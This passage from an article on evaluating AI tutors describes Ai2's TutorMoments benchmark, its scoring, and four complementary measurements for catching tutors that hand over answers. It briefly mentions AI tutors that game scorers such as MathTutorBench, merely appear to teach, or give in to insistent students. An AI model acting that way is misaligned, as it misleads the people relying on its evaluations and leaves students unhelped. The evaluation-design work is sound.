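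To test a model, the program gives it the real conversation up to one of these moments. The model then writes three messages, and a simulated student replies after each of the first two. An LLM classifies whether the model supported the student, increased the challenge, or gave more support than necessary.

Several teachers labelled each moment, and the majority label counts as correct. In an example from Ai2, the research institute behind the benchmark, two teachers thought a moment called for more challenge and one thought it called for support. A tutor that offers support there is marked wrong, even though an experienced teacher would have done the same.

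The leaderboard in Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* uses 520 moments, half calling for harder thinking and half for support, and ranks models by the average of their success rates on the two halves. A tutor that always does one or the other can therefore score at most 0.5. On a leakage test, a tutor that always asks for harder thinking could get a perfect result while leaving every struggling student stuck.

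The human tutors in the recordings responded appropriately in 46 percent of the moments when students needed support and 18 percent of the moments when they needed a challenge. These figures understate how well human tutors do, because the teachers deliberately picked moments that could have gone better.

The instructions greatly affect a model's score. Each model takes the test once with a plain request to tutor well and once with an explanation of the trade-off between support and challenge. When Macina and colleagues ran 100 of the moments with their own choice of simulated student and judge, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 for challenging students with the plain request and 0.92 with the explanation. The lower score is a better guide to what students will get from a tutor with simple instructions, and the higher one shows what the model can do when told what to look for.

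TutorMoments has limitations too. A tutor that gives away a solution gradually over ten messages may look fine in any three of them. The simulated student has the original transcript so it can keep the real student's misconceptions, but it still learns unnaturally easily. The benchmark also doesn't measure learning.

### Four measurements to use together

Four measurements together would detect the main ways a tutor can do the student's work or only appear to teach. Each covers a case the other three can easily miss.

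| Measurement | Case that the others can miss |
| --- | --- |
| A strict handover rule, with the judge's errors checked by people | The tutor makes every decision through leading questions, and the student writes the answer first |
| A count of who reached the answer first, including dialogues where nobody did | The tutor asks empty questions and the student never solves the problem |
| A new problem that the student solves without help | The tutor confirms a lucky guess |
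| The same count with an insistent student | The tutor guides cooperative students but gives in to anyone who keeps asking |

The new problem isn't enough by itself to catch leading and empty questions if the student is simulated, because a simulated student's score rises almost whatever the tutor does. This measurement most needs real learners, ideally tested some weeks later. The other three can use simulated students. With 500 dialogues, a leakage rate near 5 percent has a standard error of about one percentage point, before allowing for the judge's mistakes.

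The four tests don't include MathTutorBench's scorer because a tutor can do well on it while giving away almost every solution. If several tutors pass all four, TutorMoments is worth adding because it can identify the one that keeps helping students who were ready for something harder.

These tests need slight changes for an interviewer. The judge would look for leading questions, and the count would record who first mentioned each reason that appears in the finished form. Records of what actually happened would replace the new problem. The difficult participant would be one who agrees too easily, like the nurse who accepts any reason she is offered.
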